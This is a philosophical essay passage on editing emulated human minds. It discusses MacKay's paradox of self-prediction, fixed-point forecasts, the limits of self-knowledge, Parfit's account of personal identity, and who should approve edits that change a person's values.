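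These protections can conflict with the purpose of the tests. An operator who blocked a copy's pain signals would not find out whether the edit caused pain. Stopping a copy at the first sign of distress would spare it the rest, but the editor might then reject a useful edit because of distress that would have passed. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses a similar tension for AI developers, who should avoid creating dangerous systems but also avoid mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

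The conflict is sharpest for slow harms. To find out whether an edit makes people cold towards their families after four years, someone has to run edited copies for at least four years and let it happen to them. An editor who thought this was wrong could try only small changes that resembled well-understood medical treatments, one at a time, on a single person who had agreed to live with the result. This would produce no failed copies, but progress would be much slower, and the person would bear the risk instead of the copies.

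## Whether a mind can foresee and judge its own alteration

An emulated person who agreed to an edit would want to know beforehand what it would do to them, and afterwards whether it was an improvement. The best-known argument about such foresight comes from Donald MacKay (1922–1987), a Scottish neuroscientist who asked whether people could choose freely if their brains were machines.

### MacKay's argument

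Around 1952 MacKay described a puzzle to the Ratio Club, a small London group of scientists that included Alan Turing. He had imagined looking at any part of his own brain, and realised that other people could see some states of his visual system that he never could, because his looking at them would change them. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) traces how he then extended the idea from perception to belief.

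MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a scientist who writes down exactly what is happening in your brain and shows you the page. The argument, which he also published in the philosophy journal *Mind* that year, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the brain is a machine, and that some part of it stores everything a person believes.
2. A scientist examines that part without disturbing it and writes a complete description.
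3. The person hasn't read the description yet, so it describes a brain that doesn't believe it.
4. If the person reads and believes it, that part of their brain changes, and the description is out of date.
5. So the scientist is right to believe the description, but the person would be wrong to.
6. The same is true of any prediction about the person's choice that the scientist works out from the description.
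7. So until the person decides, there is no prediction that they would be right to accept as inevitable.

MacKay concluded that people's choices are open to them even if an outsider could predict every one. An emulated person might care more about the fourth step of his argument, because they could look up any number in their own brain, but looking might change their brain and make the number wrong.

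### Forecasts that stay true when believed

MacKay accepted that some descriptions of a person stay accurate after that person reads them. Reading a description of your own breathing may excite you and make you breathe faster, but the scientist who writes it can allow for that in advance.

In an invented example, someone breathes 12 times a minute. Reading a forecast of p breaths raises their rate by a quarter of p, because a higher number is more alarming. Their rate after reading it is

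r(p) = 12 + p/4

| Forecast they read | Their rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 12 | 15 |
| 15 | 15.75 |
| 15.75 | 15.94 |
| 16 | 16 |

A forecast of 16 is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after the person has read and believed it. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) applies the same idea to game theory. It assumes that players can predict each other perfectly and looks for outcomes they would still choose after anticipating them.

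MacKay thought a person couldn't be given an accurate description of the part of their brain that stores beliefs, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading the description was going to produce. Fink disagrees in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, arguing that a scientist could describe the brain as it will be once the person has taken in the description. Fink admits that his confidence in such solutions is only an intuition, but self-description isn't inherently contradictory. For example, "This sentence has five words" is true, even though "five" is one of the words it counts. Size is a more practical obstacle, because a brain couldn't store a list of all its synapses along with everything else the person knew.

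Whether a fixed point exists depends on how the person reacts. Breathing can rise a little or a lot, so a forecast can match the reaction it causes. But a choice between tea and coffee has only two outcomes, and a person who always did the opposite of what they read would make either forecast false. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if a being that could predict everything had to reveal its prediction to a machine built to behave this way.

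*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a related result for forecasting programs that must finish within a set time. For any such program, an engineer can design an experiment that runs the program on a description of the experiment itself and then does the opposite:

X = 1 − P

Here P is the forecast, either 0 or 1, and X is what happens. So no program of this kind can be right about every system that has access to its forecasts. It could still be right about most people, who don't set out to defy forecasts. Coghill says that if a scientist predicted he would have a full English breakfast without beans at his hotel, he would believe the prediction and it would come true, because he never has beans with a full English.

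Forecasting a probability avoids the contradiction, but may not help much. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers an idealised reasoner faced with a statement that is true only if the reasoner thinks it less than 50% likely. Confidence either way would be a mistake, so the reasoner's probability approaches 50% over time. Similarly, a forecaster might have to tell the contrary person that tea and coffee are equally likely, which that person could have guessed without a forecast.

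### What MacKay's critics said

MacKay would answer the breakfast example by saying that Coghill could have disbelieved the forecast, and that disbelief would have changed the brain it described. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) contrasts this with an eclipse. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data has to accept the date, because the eclipse will happen whatever they believe.

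The philosopher William Hasker asked about a forecast that included the person's belief in it. MacKay replied that disbelieving it would still logically make it false. Hasker objected that no forecast could meet MacKay's standard, which made the conclusion empty. Hasker's position seems stronger, because if someone is in fact going to believe a forecast and act as it predicts, it matters little in practice that disbelief would have falsified it. Coghill also finds a modal fallacy in the argument, a confusion about what is necessary, but thinks a version in terms of possible worlds would avoid it.

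C. J. F. Williams objected to the idea that a description could be valid for the scientist but not true for everyone. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) recounts Williams's example, "A is mistaken in thinking p". A can't believe this while still thinking p, but it may well be true. MacKay replied that he used "true" only for what everyone would be right to believe, so this part of the dispute is largely about what the word means.

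John Watkins proposed adding a condition to the prediction, for example "provided nobody tells her, she will choose tea". She could read and believe this without making it false, though she could no longer learn from it what she was about to do. Fink finds this fairly convincing, but Coghill doesn't think it succeeds.

Rummens and Cuypers (2010) say that the debate ended in the 1970s without a clear result. They suggest that even in a deterministic world, people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. There is still no agreement. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the existing solutions are inadequate, while *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* argues that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism.

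### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also cause what it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a computer model that predicts a fall in the stock market. Its users sell their shares, and the market falls.

Similarly, a person who expected an edit to make them calmer might feel calmer because of that expectation, like the insomnia patients who felt better after sham neurofeedback. If they expected to regret the edit, they might brood over it until they did. Either forecast would then be accurate, so whoever chose between them would also be choosing how the person felt. An editor's good record of predicting people's reactions might be partly due to this effect.

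False forecasts can steer people too. After MacKay's 1960 talk, an audience member imagined a scientist who had worked out that a stubborn man would choose prunes if told he would choose porridge. The scientist writes down "prunes" but tells the man "porridge". MacKay answered that the man had no obligation to believe what he was told, which is correct but wouldn't protect him from the scientist.

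### Studying a paused copy

An emulated person could avoid MacKay's problem by studying a copy of themselves. The operator would save the copy and leave it paused, so nothing the person learned about the copy's brain would change it. Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), argues more generally that self-reference can't stop one agent from predicting another. Alice can seal her prediction of Bob's choice in an envelope and let him open it after he has chosen, so that he learns she knew only when it is too late to defy her.

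However, the person and the copy are identical only at the moment of copying. After a month of study, the person has a month of memories that the copy lacks, including everything they have learned about it. They have therefore learned how they were a month ago. This hardly matters for a lasting trait such as a fear of dogs. It matters more for a decision about an edit, because studying the copy was meant to influence that decision.

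The person could also have the operator edit the copy and run it to see what happened. But the person would then know the results, which the copy had not seen, and knowing them could change how the person reacted. To find out how they would react to a forecast, they would have to show it to a fresh copy, correct it based on what that copy did, and try again with another. The forecasts might settle within a few rounds, as in the table of breathing rates, but with a contrary person they never would. Brains can also behave chaotically, so even a good forecast would be right only in broad terms. Another problem is that every copy might be conscious.

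### Three million years of reading

A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and a year has about 31.6 million seconds. Someone who inspected one synapse a second without a break would need

10¹⁴ / (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 million years

If the emulation ran a million times faster than a living brain, its friends would wait only about three years, but it would still experience more than three million years and forget nearly everything it read. A million copies could split the reading and finish in about three years each, but no single copy would know the whole brain.

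Any conscious knowledge of one's own brain would therefore have to come from summaries. A program might calculate the average synaptic strength in each of 1,000 regions, and a person could read the results in 17 minutes. But each average would represent 100 billion synapses, and very different brains could have the same averages. To design a better summary, someone would have to know which differences between brains matter, and editors don't yet know that. The idealised reasoner in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* has the same kind of limited self-knowledge. It learns the patterns in its own beliefs that it can write down efficiently, and its errors shrink gradually.

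An edit may be much easier to summarise than the brain it changes. Shiu and colleagues could completely describe one change to their fly model in a few words, halving the strength of every inhibitory synapse, but they still had to run the model to find out what the change did.

### A self-model that doesn't feel like a model

Reading about your own brain would probably not change how it feels to be you. In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that the brain builds a model of the whole person, including their body, feelings and thoughts, and that we don't experience this self-model as a model. He calls it "transparent" because we look through it like a clean window. He thinks this happens because we have no access to the earlier processing that produces the model, so we seem to be in direct contact with ourselves.

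In the rubber-hand illusion, a volunteer watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand in the same rhythm as the volunteer's own hidden hand. Many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, although they know it isn't. An emulated person could likewise see their self-model on a screen as a set of numbers and still not feel that it was a model. If someone edited it to make them more confident, they might simply feel that they had become more capable, whether or not they had.

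The illusion shows that the brain's model of the body can be wrong without feeling wrong. It is weaker evidence for Metzinger's larger claim that there is no self apart from the model. But even if only the smaller claim is true, a mind would have trouble judging an edit to itself from the inside. People who train their own brain activity already make similar mistakes about what has changed.

Metzinger suggests that a system that experienced its entire self-model as a model would no longer feel that it was someone. If he is right, and if editing an emulation could make its self-model noticeable in this way, an emulated person who sought complete insight into their own mind might lose the sense of being someone.

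### When an edit changes what someone values

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether an edit was a good idea if the edit changed the person's values. Suppose a musician with 30 free hours a week is considering an edit that would make her care more about mathematics than music. She now gives an hour of music three points and an hour of mathematics one, and the edit would swap the two scores.

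| | Without the edit: 25 hours of music, 5 of mathematics | With the edit: 5 hours of music, 25 of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by her present values | 80 | 40 |
| Scored by her values after the edit | 40 | 80 |

An emulated mind can see an edit to itself as a loss beforehand and a gain afterwards without being mistaken about the facts either time.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where one of her main examples is having a first child. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned in any other way and also changes what they care about most. People often decide by imagining how each outcome would feel and asking which they would prefer. Before a transformative experience, they don't know how it will feel, and they don't yet have the preferences they will judge it by. Paul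 suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

One reply is that people facing this choice could ask those who have already made it. An edited copy of the musician would be unusually well placed to answer, since it was the same as her until the edit. It could tell her whether she was likely to be satisfied. But it would be judging by its new values, so its answer would fill in only the bottom row of the table.

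Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to choose between the rows. People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, craves a drug but wants the craving not to control him, so removing it would make him more like the person he wants to be. The woman who begged her family to keep her from the dial on her stimulator was in a similar position. By this standard, the musician has a good reason to accept the edit if she already wishes she cared more about mathematics.

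But an edit could also change those higher desires. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad to have his craving. An editor could turn the unwilling addict into the willing one without changing the addiction. His desires would no longer conflict, but it's hard to see this as a cure. To judge whether an edit succeeded, we therefore need to know what the person wanted before it, as well as whether their desires fit together afterward.

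### How much of the earlier person remains

After enough editing, it may be unclear whether the earlier person's wishes should still count. MacKay thought that if surgeons turned an angry man into a peaceable one, the result would in a sense be "a different man". Religious conversion, by contrast, he believed could change someone without doing violence to their personality.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) treats the psychological connection between two stages of a life as a matter of degree. The stages are connected by memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as normally hold from one day to the next. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of strong connections links them, even if they have few direct connections to each other.

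Suppose that each edit preserves 90% of a person's connections, chosen independently each time. After n edits, the share that still connects them to the original person is

0.9ⁿ

That is 48% after seven edits and 12% after twenty. Each version is strongly connected to the one before, so psychological continuity never breaks, but the last version has little in common with the first. Parfit thought these relations matter more than whether the first and last versions count as the same person. This problem therefore differs from whether someone survives uploading. Even if the musician survived all twenty edits, she might reasonably doubt that her present self should make binding decisions for the last version.

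Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman shows how hard such decisions can be. The nobleman will inherit a large estate and intends to give it to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. Years later, he does ask her to revoke it. If she keeps her promise, she overrules her husband's present wishes for the sake of his younger self, who may no longer exist.

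### Who should approve an edit

Suppose an emulated man wants an editor to remove his jealousy. He could judge the change beforehand, judge it afterwards, or leave the judgment to an unedited copy of himself.

If he decides beforehand, the edit can't have influenced his judgement. He knows how jealousy has harmed him, but not what it would be like to love his partner without it. If he agrees to make the edit permanent, he also binds, as the nobleman did, someone who may have good reasons to object. Refusing beforehand can be just as mistaken. Someone with severe depression might turn down an edit they would later be grateful for, because they can't believe anything will help.

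After an edit to reduce his jealousy, an emulated person knows what the change is like, but the edit may have produced his approval of it. It might also have weakened his love for his partner, and he might not care enough to miss it. If 95% of people approved after a good edit and 95% after a bad one, their approval would not be evidence either way. Complaints could be more useful, because someone who objects to an edit that tends to make people contented probably has a reason.

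The unedited copy keeps the old values and attachments, so it might notice that the man no longer asks his partner about her day. It would also be good at catching factual mistakes, such as believing that dead friends are still alive, as in Sotala's example.

On questions of value, the unedited copy is less reliable because it largely shares the earlier self's values. If an edit removed a racial prejudice, the copy would still have the prejudice and might think the edited person had become naive. The copy also has no experience of life after the edit. If it keeps running, it will develop its own memories and interests, and in this case it would presumably be in love with the same woman.

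If the man approves both before and after the edit and the copy agrees, that is fairly strong evidence in favor of an edit that leaves most of his values alone. The evidence is weaker for a long series of edits. Each version might approve the next, and a fresh copy of the previous version might agree every time, yet the result could still be someone the original man would have hated to become. Using the original copy to review every edit would catch this, but it would let one past self veto the choices of all later versions.

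Even after a month's trial, the man would find it hard to judge the edit fairly. If the operator restored his saved state before asking him to decide, he would forget the month and have to rely on a report from his edited self, whose values he would no longer share. To let him remember the month, an editor would have to transfer the memories without the new values. If that worked, he would remember being calm while his partner spent the evening with another man, and the memory would make him jealous.
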